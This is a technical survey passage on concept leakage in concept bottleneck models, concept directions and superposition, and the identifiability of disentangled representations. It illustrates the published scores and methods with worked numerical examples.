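OIS and NIS cannot detect when a concept prediction depends on unrelated parts of a picture, because both scores compare predictions only with labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested whether concept predictions change when someone alters those parts, and neither score distinguished the models prone to this from the others.

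### CTL and ICL

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage directly in terms of information. Their concepts-task leakage score, CTL, asks how much more a unit reveals about the label than the true concept does:

CTL for concept i = max(0, [I(unit i; y) − I(ci; y)] / H(y))

In the OR example, the label is 1 in three quarters of the pictures, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. The leaky unit provides all 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of c1 leaves no uncertainty about the label when c1 is present and 1 bit when it is absent. The average is 0.5 bits, so the true value provides 0.31 bits. CTL for c1 is therefore (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81, or about 0.62. If the unit for c2 is clean, the model's average CTL is 0.31.

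The interconcept leakage score, ICL, asks whether two units share more information than their concepts do:

ICL for concepts i and j = max(0, I(unit i; unit j) / √(H(unit i) H(unit j)) − I(ci; cj) / √(H(ci) H(cj)))

The leaky unit for c1 has an entropy of 1.5 bits and shares 0.5 bits of information with a clean unit for c2. The true concepts share no information, so ICL is 0.5 / √1.5, or about 0.41.

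Parisini and colleagues tested the scores against the harm that leakage does to corrections. They call this harm the intervention score:

S_int = (accuracy of a classifier trained on the true concepts) − (accuracy of the model's own classifier when given the true concepts)

In the OR example, a classifier trained on the true concepts is always right, and the model's own classifier is right 75% of the time, so S_int is 0.25. Much larger problems may not show up in ordinary accuracy. On *3D Shapes*, two models both predicted concepts and labels with perfect accuracy to three decimal places, but one had an S_int of 0 and the other had 0.674.

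The table shows how strongly each leakage score correlated with S_int across models. "Low" and "high" describe how strongly the true concepts depend on each other. TabularToy is an artificial numerical dataset, and HAM10K is a dataset of skin photographs.

| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, low | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| *dSprites*, low | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| *3D Shapes*, low | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
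| TabularToy, high | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| *dSprites*, high | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| *3D Shapes*, high | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores outperform OIS on every data set. CTL did, but ICL had a lower correlation with S_int than OIS in three of the eight rows. CTL is still far from a perfect predictor of S_int, since its correlations correspond to between 24% and 71% of the variation.

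Parisini and colleagues have stronger evidence against OIS from their baseline, the hard bottleneck. It turns every concept prediction into 0 or 1, and they train its two parts separately, with the second part learning from the true concepts, so it has almost no way to leak. A 0-or-1 unit that always matches its concept can't carry any other information, and the second part never learned to use patterns in the errors. CTL and ICL were close to zero for hard bottlenecks on every data set. OIS was not, and was often about as high as for models that leaked badly. It also varied a lot when they recomputed it for the same model, because each run trains new networks. NIS was very high for hard bottlenecks and tended to fall as leakage increased.

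CTL and ICL can also miss errors. Suppose the two units in the OR example are swapped, so that the unit for c1 copies c2 and the unit for c2 copies c1. Each concept is equally informative about the label, so both scores are 0 even though both units are wrong. The scores therefore need to be read alongside concept accuracy, which would be 50% here and would reveal the mistake. CTL also depends on the chosen label, as Λ does, so it will miss leaked information that is irrelevant to the current task, even if that information matters for another task.

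### What causes leakage

Training a whole bottleneck model at once minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error, where λ is a weight. Leakage lowers the label error without necessarily raising the concept error. Parisini and colleagues found four conditions that encourage leakage.

The first is weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as λ increased, but not to zero. Above a λ of about 10, training put so much weight on the concepts that models often learned the task badly or leaked more again.

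Units with too much room also encourage leakage. For yes-or-no concepts, logits leaked more than probabilities, and raising λ did less to prevent it.

An incomplete list of concepts leaves out information the model needs. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their medical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts covers, so the model may encode that information in the unit for tumour grade.

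Finally, the part of the model that computes the answer may be too simple. Suppose the label is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear rule can compute this from the true concepts, and the best one is right for three of the four combinations. But the units can make up for it:

| c1 | c2 | Label | Unit for c1 | Unit for c2 | Sum of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
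| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A threshold of 0.5 still predicts both concepts perfectly, and the linear rule "answer 1 if the sum exceeds 1.25" is now always right. If someone replaces the predictions with the true concepts, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the rule is right only for the first combination, so S_int is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In the experiments, using a linear classifier for a non-linear task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. This is awkward for designers, who often choose linear classifiers because they are easy to interpret.

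Concept embedding models represent each concept by a pair of vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and use the predicted probability to blend them. Only the probability has to match the concept label, so the vectors can carry other information about the picture. The models' task accuracy stayed essentially the same with up to 90% of the CUB concepts removed, which suggests that they don't depend much on the named concepts. Stronger concept supervision made the vectors more informative about their own concepts, but also about the others.

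Corrections still work well in many of these models, which may be partly due to leakage. Training often includes random corrections, which select the vector that matches the true concept. On TabularToy and CUB, Parisini and colleagues found that the matching vectors carried more information about the label than the others. A correction can therefore improve the answer by selecting a vector that already contains information about the label. They did not find this effect on the other three data sets.

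### Leakage scores in the 2026 benchmarks

The field has not settled on one score. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still reports OIS and NIS. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) chose CTL for a benchmark that tests bottleneck models on several properties besides accuracy. They compared six supervised models on CUB and two sets of photographs with labelled parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. Hard bottlenecks had almost no leakage, while soft ones, which pass on continuous values, consistently had more.

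Their results on PartImageNet show how much of a model's accuracy can come from leakage. The data set has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts identified the class only about 12% of the time. Hard bottlenecks reached 9% or 10%. Soft ones reached 71% to 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. All of them predicted the concepts with 98% or 99% accuracy. Most of the soft models' success in identifying classes must therefore come from something other than the true values of the concepts.

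Alshami and colleagues suggest that high concept accuracy limits leakage, but these figures are hard to reconcile with that claim. The average CTL can be small even when the total leakage is large, because CTL is calculated for each unit separately. If the 158 classes were equally common, the label would have an entropy of 7.3 bits. Forty units that each leaked a different 0.2 bits could together account for all 7.3 bits, and the average CTL would still be below 0.03.

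The benchmark also combines CTL with two other scores into an "intervention risk":

risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity)

EPG is the share of a concept's evidence that falls inside the right part of the picture. Purity is high if each true concept matches one unit much better than any other. Soft models tended to have higher accuracy and higher risk. Alshami and colleagues call the sum a heuristic, and it deserves caution because EPG depends heavily on the method used to locate the evidence. For the standard bottleneck model on CUB, one method gave an EPG of 0.28 and another gave 0.65, a difference that would by itself change the risk by 0.37.

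Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, judge models by what corrections achieve. For tasks in which a model advises an expert, their main measure is the model's accuracy after corrections minus the accuracy of an ordinary network. A bottleneck model that reaches 90% after corrections has a gain of 5 points over a network that reaches 85%. The team built artificial tasks, such as sorting pictures of robots into two types by their body parts, because existing data sets leave too much unknown. Of the 123 papers on bottleneck models that they reviewed, 72 used the CUB photographs, whose concept labels are noisy and partly missing. With the artificial tasks, a researcher knows the exact rule that links concepts to labels and can choose how many concept labels to omit or corrupt, and so can tell whether a failure comes from the model or the data.

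Gain measures practical benefit, not leakage. A model whose units carry extra information could score well if corrections leave that information intact, and badly if they erase it.

### Is some leakage worth keeping?

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on OIS and NIS, now argues against trying to remove all leakage, because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. If the list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", a model restricted to the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. Unless the missing information reaches the classifier some other way, the model will be too inaccurate to use.

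Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defines "benign leakage" by two conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** The encoding keeps the information about the label that the listed concepts lack.
- **Localization.** What the encoding says about a listed concept sits in the part that a correction changes, separate from the extra information.

To encourage both, he adds a term to the training objective that penalises wrong answers after all the listed concepts have been set to their true values. He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency under certain assumptions, including that localization already holds. He does not prove that localization will hold, but hypothesises that networks prefer simple solutions and that using the corrected values directly is simpler than encoding the same concepts again elsewhere.

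His main experiment uses CUB with only 22 concepts. One model learned its two parts separately and had little opportunity to leak. The other had 500 unnamed units in addition to the 22 concept units and was trained with the new term.

| | Separately trained model | Model with 500 extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on bird species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Area under the ROC curve for concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

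The second model also responded well to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5. Without the new training term, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that the claim that leakage makes models uninterpretable often can't be tested, because nobody specifies which measure of interpretability should get worse.

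The experiment refutes the claim that extra information always makes corrections useless. It is weaker evidence that leakage into concept units is harmless, because the extra information in this model had 500 units of its own. Espinosa Zarlenga counts that as leakage, but information stored in separate units need not change what a person can learn from reading the unit for "black wings". He reports that the new term also restored the effect of corrections in logit models and concept embedding models, where the named units or vectors can themselves carry extra information. However, effective corrections do not prove that those units or vectors are free of leakage, given what Parisini and colleagues found about concept embedding models.

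The overlap in weights is also limited because it compares only the five largest weights, and hundreds of small ones could together have more influence on the answer. The difference of almost 26 percentage points in accuracy suggests that the unnamed units matter a great deal.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. The second point is doubtful, because a hard bottleneck computes its answer from the listed concepts alone. Those concepts explain the answer completely, even when it is wrong, but they cannot explain the true label.

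The two sides disagree most about what to do when the concepts are not enough for the task. Parisini and colleagues advise first checking how well a classifier does with the true concepts. If even a complex classifier does badly and no further concepts are available, they conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based approach. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this would rule out most real tasks. He also sets aside some safety concerns, such as reliance on accidental patterns in the training data, because they affect all neural networks. But he acknowledges that leakage can severely impair corrections when new data differ from the training data, which happens often in medicine.

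The case for limiting each named unit to its own concept is stronger when people read or edit individual units. A model can still keep the additional information in separate units that are openly unnamed, as the model with 500 extra units did, and its developers can report the accuracy with and without them. A doctor would then know that the named concepts alone give, say, 48% accuracy and that any further accuracy depends on information she can't inspect.

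## Concepts stored as directions that overlap

Some of the mixing in single units comes only from the choice of axes. Both units of encoder D, the rotation, mix colour and size, but turning its axes by about 37° separates the two.

A concept can therefore lie along a direction, which is a fixed combination of units. A concept with many values, such as profession, may need several directions, whose combinations form a subspace. Some concepts are stored non-linearly instead, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* includes such features among the causes of mixed neurons. Single units can still be the right axes in some cases. Arora and colleagues built a method that traces a language model's computations directly through its neurons.

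### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a popular way to find a concept's direction. For "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to tell their encodings apart at one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

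The researcher can then use the vector to test whether the concept matters for an answer. She moves the encoding of each zebra picture slightly along the "striped" vector and checks whether the network's score for "zebra" rises. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra pictures whose "zebra" score rises. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and keep only concepts whose TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5.

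A vector can capture more than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes.

The vector found for a concept also depends on how it was computed. The direction an encoding moves when a concept changes may be far from the direction a classifier uses to detect that concept, because the classifier must also cancel out the influence of other concepts. In encoder B, making the ball redder moves the encoding along (0.8, 0.6), but a linear probe measures colour along (2.86, −2.14), which is about 74° away.

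### Reading one direction when two overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a network stores "beard" along a direction u and "necktie" along a direction v, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.3. A picture with a beard of strength a and a necktie of strength b has the encoding a·u + b·v. Someone who reads the beard by projecting this encoding onto u gets

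a + 0.3 b

A clean-shaven man with a necktie of strength 2 therefore gets a beard reading of 0.6.

Projecting onto (u − 0.3 v) / 0.91 corrects the error and gives exactly a, because the necktie's contribution cancels. The correction increases the noise in the reading by only 5% here, but for encoder B, whose two directions have a cosine of 0.96, it multiplies the noise by about 3.6.

No such correction can work for every input if there are more concepts than dimensions, which is the case the superposition hypothesis describes. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so additional concepts have to overlap with others. For example, three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart, which gives each pair a cosine of −0.5. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting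 the negative values to zero gives the right answer. But if all three are present with equal strength, they cancel out, and the encoding is the same as if none were present.

Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied it with rare, uncorrelated features, where overlap looks like interference that a network has to keep small and filter out. This account may not fit concepts that often occur together, such as beards and neckties.

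### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change the network itself so that its axes point towards chosen concepts. Their module replaces a batch normalisation layer, a standard component that puts units on a common scale but leaves them correlated. It works as follows:

1. Subtract each unit's average, so that the encodings are centred on zero.
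2. Multiply the result by a matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the units. Every unit then has a variance of 1, and no two units are correlated. This is called whitening.
3. Rotate the axes so that examples of the first concept get the highest possible values on the first axis, examples of the second concept on the second axis, and so on. Rotation does not bring the correlations back.
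4. During training, alternate between two tasks. Train the network on its ordinary task with the rotation fixed, and after every 20 batches, update the rotation on the concept examples with everything else fixed.

When colour and size are independent, whitening turns encoder B's two units, which have a correlation of 0.96, into two uncorrelated ones. The right rotation then recovers both factors exactly.

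Chen and colleagues tested the module in four standard image networks that classify photographs of scenes. After one extra pass through the training data, accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the original. They also divided the similarity between encodings of different concepts by the similarity between encodings of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with whitening. It was still 0.85 in a network also trained to classify the concepts, so a network can learn to recognise concepts without giving them separate directions.

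However, an axis does not always represent the concept it is named after. When the module was in the second layer, the pictures with the highest values on the "airplane" axis generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background. Chen and colleagues see this as a useful discovery about what early layers can represent, but a person who trusted the label would be misled.

They also raise an important objection to their own method: removing all correlation may be too strict, because concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" really do go together. The ball pictures show what can go wrong. Suppose encoder A copies colour and size perfectly, and the two have a correlation of 0.5 in the pictures. Whitened units can't be correlated, so they can't both remain copies. The rotation that fits the two concepts best gives

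M1 = 1.12 G1 − 0.30 G2

M2 = −0.30 G1 + 1.12 G2

After whitening, enlarging a ball without repainting it lowers the colour unit's value, so whitening has mixed size and colour in an encoder that had kept them separate. Chen and colleagues suggest a weaker version that removes correlation only between broad topics and lets related concepts within a topic stay correlated. These topics are much like the blocks in block-wise alignment.

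### Four measures for a subspace

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measures for a concept's subspace. Each uses a linear probe:

- Retention is the accuracy with which the probe predicts the concept from the subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy with which it predicts the concept from what remains after the subspace has been removed.
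- Purity is the probe's error rate when it predicts another concept from the subspace.
- Interference is its error rate when it predicts the other concept from what remains.

Retention and purity should be high, and leakage and interference should be low. "Leakage" here means information about a concept that lies outside the concept's own subspace. This differs from concept leakage in a bottleneck model, which is extra information inside a concept's unit.

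The first test used BERT, a language model that turned each of many short biographies into a single encoding. The concepts were gender, with two labels, and profession, with 28. One method of finding the subspaces used the weights of a linear classifier. The other was LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023 to erase concepts. LEACE whitens the encoding, finds the directions that vary with the concept, and removes them. No linear probe can then recover the concept from the data used to fit LEACE.

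| Subspace and method | Retention (%) | Leakage (%) | Purity (%) | Interference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, linear classifier | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender, ideal result | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession, linear classifier | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, ideal result | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

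(The ideal values come from probes on the full encoding and from always guessing the most common label. Retention can slightly exceed the ideal because probes on fewer dimensions sometimes generalise better.)

The classifier's gender direction predicts gender almost perfectly, but so does the encoding with that direction removed. BERT therefore stores gender redundantly, in more than one subspace, so high retention alone does not show that a method has found all of a concept.

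The results also depend on which concept's subspace is used. From the gender subspace, a probe predicts profession no better than always guessing the most common one, as expected, since a single direction can hardly distinguish 28 professions. But a probe can predict gender from LEACE's profession subspace 73% of the time, and removing that subspace raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

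### Why there is no single amount of mixing

A concept can sometimes be read from an encoder's units in more than one way. Suppose an encoder has three units, M1 = G1, M2 = G2 and M3 = G1 + G2, where G1 is colour and G2 is size. Colour can be read perfectly from M1 or from M3 − M2, and size from M2 or from M3 − M1.

| Reading for colour | Reading for size | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | M2 | 0 |
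| M3 − M2 | M2 | −0.71 |
| M3 − M2 | M3 − M1 | 0.5 |

All these readings are exact, and the network is the same in every row, yet one researcher could report that colour and size are perpendicular and another that they overlap substantially. When only the colour changes, the encoding moves in only one direction, (1, 0, 1), but finding that direction requires changing the colour by itself or having data in which colour and size are uncorrelated.

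Naowarat and colleagues also studied how HuBERT, a speech model, encodes phones (individual speech sounds) and speaker identity. They estimated the subspaces from 40 speakers and tested them on 40 others. LEACE's phone subspace gave 82.6% accuracy on phones, compared with 87.8% for the full encoding. Its speaker subspace gave only 48.9% accuracy on speakers, compared with 79.9% for the full encoding. The rest of the encoding still gave 54.4%, so LEACE's guarantee of no leakage evidently does not extend to new speakers.

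Using 1,172 speakers to estimate the subspace helped, but only a much larger subspace captured most of the speaker information:

| Dimensions in the speaker subspace (of 768) | Retention (%) | Leakage (%) | Purity (%) | Interference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |

The speaker subspace contains little information about phones when it has 40 dimensions, but when it has 500, a probe can read the phone from it about 70% of the time. Any measurement of mixing between two concepts therefore needs to be reported with how the subspaces were found, how many dimensions they have, and how much of each concept lies outside them, because a low figure may mean only that the method missed most of the concept.

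### Concepts that occur together

Correlated data can make concept vectors overlap. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Explaining Explainability* by training networks on three versions of a dataset of artificial pictures of coloured shapes. When colours and shapes were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive overlap. When triangles were the only red shapes, the cosine between the two vectors was slightly positive. When every triangle was red and nothing else was, it was close to 1.

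This overlap can lead to false explanations. The network trained on the second version had to recognise striped triangles of any colour. It found all 2,374 of them in the test pictures, so it probably did not rely on red, yet "red" got a high TCAV score because its vector overlapped with the one for "triangle". Nicolson and colleagues also found negative cosines between colours, so the "red" vector partly stands for "not blue" and "not green".

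In CelebA, beards and neckties often occur together because both are common in the photographs of men. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that the vectors for such concepts point in similar directions. They push the vectors apart by minimising

(error of the concept vectors) + α × (sum of squared differences between CCᵀ and the identity matrix)

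Each row of C is a concept vector, so if the vectors have length 1, the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between them. A pair with a cosine of 0.3 adds 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 to the second term. If α is too small, the vectors still overlap, and if it is too large, they become perpendicular but no longer match their concepts.

With suitable values of α, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and, on average, still detected their concepts about as accurately as before. Accuracy rose for "pale skin" but fell for "young". When Erogullari and colleagues used an image generator to add a necktie to a face, the original vector also added a moustache and glasses, which the corrected vector largely avoided.

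The correction assumes that the correct directions are perpendicular, which is not always true. Erogullari and colleagues started from vectors that, for a yes-or-no concept, point from the average encoding without the concept to the average encoding with it. Suppose encoder A copies a ball's colour and size, each coded −1 or 1, and that three quarters of the red balls are large and three quarters of the blue balls are small. The red balls' encodings average (1, 0.5) and the blue balls' average (−1, −0.5), so the colour vector points along (2, 1). Likewise, the size vector points along (1, 2). Their cosine is 0.8 although encoder A mixes nothing. Pushing the vectors apart evenly until they are perpendicular gives the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

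With encoder B and independent factors, the vectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and their cosine is 0.96. Pushing them apart evenly, as before, gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), but these are the original units, which mix colour and size. A step of 1 along the supposed colour vector would make the ball redder by 2.86 and smaller by 2.14. A high cosine can therefore come from the pictures or from the network, and we can't tell which from the cosine alone.

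### Dividing the variance jointly

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, avoid comparing vectors and ask how much of a layer's variance each concept explains once the others are taken into account. Their method, published in August 2026, has four steps:

1. Put all the labelled concepts into one table, together with the outcome that the network predicts.
2. Find the combination of concepts and the combination of units that vary together most strongly. Subtract them and repeat with what is left, until a new pair adds almost nothing.
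3. For each pair, divide the explained variance among the original concepts. The concept with the largest weight comes first, and each later one gets only what it adds.
4. Report the remaining variance as unexplained.

Suppose colour and size have a correlation of 0.5, and a layer has a single unit that copies colour. Taken separately, colour explains 100% of the unit's variance and size appears to explain 25%. ICON accounts for colour first and correctly attributes none of the variance to size.

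The result is less clear if the unit depends on both concepts, for example if M = 1.1 G1 + G2. ICON gives colour 77% and size 23%, because it assigns all the shared variance to the slightly stronger concept. Averaging over both orders would give 52% and 48%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to divide shared variance, and say they chose their rule to reduce false alarms.

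The rule seems to achieve that. Rane and colleagues inserted a picture of a microscope lens into photographs of skin and trained networks to detect melanoma. They audited one network that had never seen the lens in training, using pictures in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while linear probes gave it up to 12%. Across networks that had learned to use the lens to different degrees, ICON's figure for the final layer rose to 43%.

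They also tested a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's predictions mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This drop is stronger evidence that the network relied on sex than the variance shares alone, because retraining removed the correlation from the data instead of correcting for it.

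ICON detects only linear links and covers only the concepts it is given. The unexplained share can indicate that something is missing, but not whether it is a concept or a non-linear link.

### Is overlap between correlated concepts an error?

Kim and colleagues consider it natural and expected for related concepts, such as brown and black hair, to overlap. Nicolson and colleagues say that "blue" and "sky" are inherently linked and should not be treated as independent. Erogullari and colleagues, however, treat overlap as a fault to be corrected. Knowing why the concepts are correlated resolves much of this disagreement.

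Red and blue exclude each other by definition. A ball repainted from blue to red stops being blue, so a "red" vector that points partly away from "blue" describes the change correctly. But a man who takes off his necktie keeps his beard. If the network's beard reading falls when the tie comes off, that reading mixes the two concepts in the causal sense.

The same overlap may still help the network make predictions. In a blurred photograph, a necktie is evidence that the person is a man and so more likely to have a beard. This overlap is an error for someone who wants to know whether the beard is visible or to edit it separately, but not necessarily for a network making predictions from unclear images.

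Pictures that break the correlation, such as women in neckties and bearded men without them, can show whether a reading follows the beard or the tie. Nicolson and colleagues' third version of the data has no such pictures, because "red" and "triangle" always occur together. If a method forces the two vectors apart, nothing in that data shows which vector represents which concept.

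## Whether disentangled concepts can be recovered from data

Correlation between concepts is one obstacle to recovering them from data. Another is that a mixed encoding can fit unlabelled data exactly as well as an unmixed one, even when the concepts are independent. Concepts are identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions determine them up to harmless changes, such as reordering or rescaling.

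### Why pictures alone are not enough

Suppose colour and size are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Encoder A copies them, and encoder D rotates them to give M1 = 0.8 G1 + 0.6 G2 and M2 = −0.6 G1 + 0.8 G2.

When G1 and G2 follow independent bell curves, the probability of a combination depends only on G1² + G2², and a rotation doesn't change that sum. For example, the ball with G1 = 0.5 and G2 = −0.5 gets M1 = 0.1 and M2 = −0.7, and both pairs of squares add up to 0.5. M1 and M2 are therefore also independent and follow the same bell curves as colour and size.

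Suppose a second drawing program picks values for M1 and M2 at random, computes the colour as 0.8 M1 − 0.6 M2 and the size as 0.6 M1 + 0.8 M2, and paints the ball. It produces every picture exactly as often as the original program does. But its generative factors are M1 and M2, so for this program encoder D is disentangled and encoder A is mixed. Someone who sees only the pictures can't tell which program made them.

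Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same problem arises for any two or more independent, continuous factors. Infinitely many reversible transformations scramble the factors so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the distribution stays the same. If the factors don't follow bell curves, the scrambling has to be curved. For example, if colour and size are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can stretch each scale so that its values follow a bell curve, rotate, and compress the results back to between 0 and 1. One such rotation moves a ball at (0.69, 0.31) to (0.54, 0.24), and the new values are still independent and evenly spread.

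*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help recover the true factors. But the theorem is about arbitrary data. Real pictures may have some structure that favours the true factors, and a method may happen to produce encodings with that structure more readily than others. This built-in tendency is called an inductive bias.

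### An experiment with 12,600 models

Locatello and colleagues tested how well existing methods work in practice by training six kinds of variational autoencoder, including β-VAE, on seven data sets. These included dSprites, 3D Shapes, and harder versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. For each method and data set, they tried six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds each. (A seed determines random choices in training, such as the starting weights.) They rated the resulting 12,600 models with six disentanglement scores.

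On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. A run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

This would matter less if people could recognise the good models without labels, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to do so. Reconstruction error and similar measures had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Settings that worked well on one data set were then tried on another, where they did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, or 54.9% if a different disentanglement score was also used. Choosing the settings on the same data set with the same score raised the figure to 80.7%, but computing that score requires labels, which the methods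 are supposed to do without.

The penalties made the values drawn from the latent variables less correlated. But researchers usually use the means of the latent variables as the encoding, and with one exception, these means became more correlated as the penalty grew.

The experiment is strong evidence that these six methods are unreliable, because it tested them on simple artificial pictures with independent factors, which are about the most favourable data possible. It is weaker evidence about learning without labels in general, because all six used the same type of model, the same architecture and ten latent variables.

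### Added information that settles the answer

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general way to check whether a set of assumptions is enough to identify the factors. Some redescriptions of the factors fit the assumptions about how the factors are distributed, and some fit the assumptions about how the factors turn into data. Under certain technical conditions, the factors are identifiable if every redescription that fits both is harmless. If the factors are independent and normally distributed, and the data is a linear mix of them, rotations fit both, so more information is needed.

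Labels are the most direct remedy. A researcher who knows that two balls have the same colour but different sizes can see that encoder A's colour unit gives them the same reading, while both of encoder D's units give them different readings.

Pairs of pictures can rule out encoder D without labels if the pictures in each pair differ in only one factor. When the ball in one picture is larger by 1 than the ball in the other, only M2 changes in encoder A, while in encoder D M1 changes by 0.6 and M2 by 0.8. A method that looks for encodings where as few units as possible differ within each pair will reject D, and nobody has to specify which factor changed. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs that differ in an unknown number of concepts and provably recovers the ones that vary, up to order and scale.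 But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it can't separate them.

An auxiliary variable is something else the researcher observes about each picture, such as which workshop made the ball. Suppose colour has a variance of 4 and size a variance of 1 in one workshop, and the reverse in another. The covariance of encoder D's units is then −0.48 × 4 + 0.48 × 1 = −1.44 in the first workshop and 1.44 in the second. These values cancel in the pooled pictures, but a method that requires independent units within each workshop will reject D and accept A.

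Interventions give researchers the most control because they choose which factor changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, what researchers can identify inside a network depends on which changes they can make or observe.

### Finding concepts in a trained network

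Interpretability researchers often study networks that somebody else trained, and they may have no labels. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out when the factors' directions can be found in such a network. They assume that the encoding is a reversible linear blend of the factors, so finding the directions means undoing the blend. The table lists four methods and the conditions under which each provably succeeds.

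| Method | Condition on the factors | Condition on the network or the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The network stores the factors in perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis | Independent, and at most one follows a bell curve | None beyond the linear blend |
| Disjoint mechanisms | None | Each factor affects different pixels |
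| Independent mechanisms | None | The factors' effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and their relative strengths vary between pictures |

(The last two methods also require a network that ignores any change in the pixels that the factors could not have caused.)

Independent component analysis can rule out encoder D when the factors don't follow bell curves. If colour and size are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, M1 is 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 or −1.4, and each of these values occurs with only one value of M2, so the units are dependent even though they are uncorrelated. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, because independent component analysis assumes a linear blend, and only a nonlinear function could mix such factors and still produce independent units.

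The first two methods fail when concepts are correlated, as they usually are in photographs. The other two instead use the pixels that each factor changes. If one factor changes only a bird's wings and another only its head, they affect different pixels, even if certain wings and heads often occur together.

Perpendicular effects are a weaker requirement and can leave the old ambiguity unresolved. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky divided into a left and a right part. If both parts always affect the picture equally strongly, the overall brightness of the sky and the contrast between its halves also have perpendicular effects, so perpendicularity alone can't identify "left" and "right" as the factors. The relative strengths of the effects have to vary to resolve the ambiguity.

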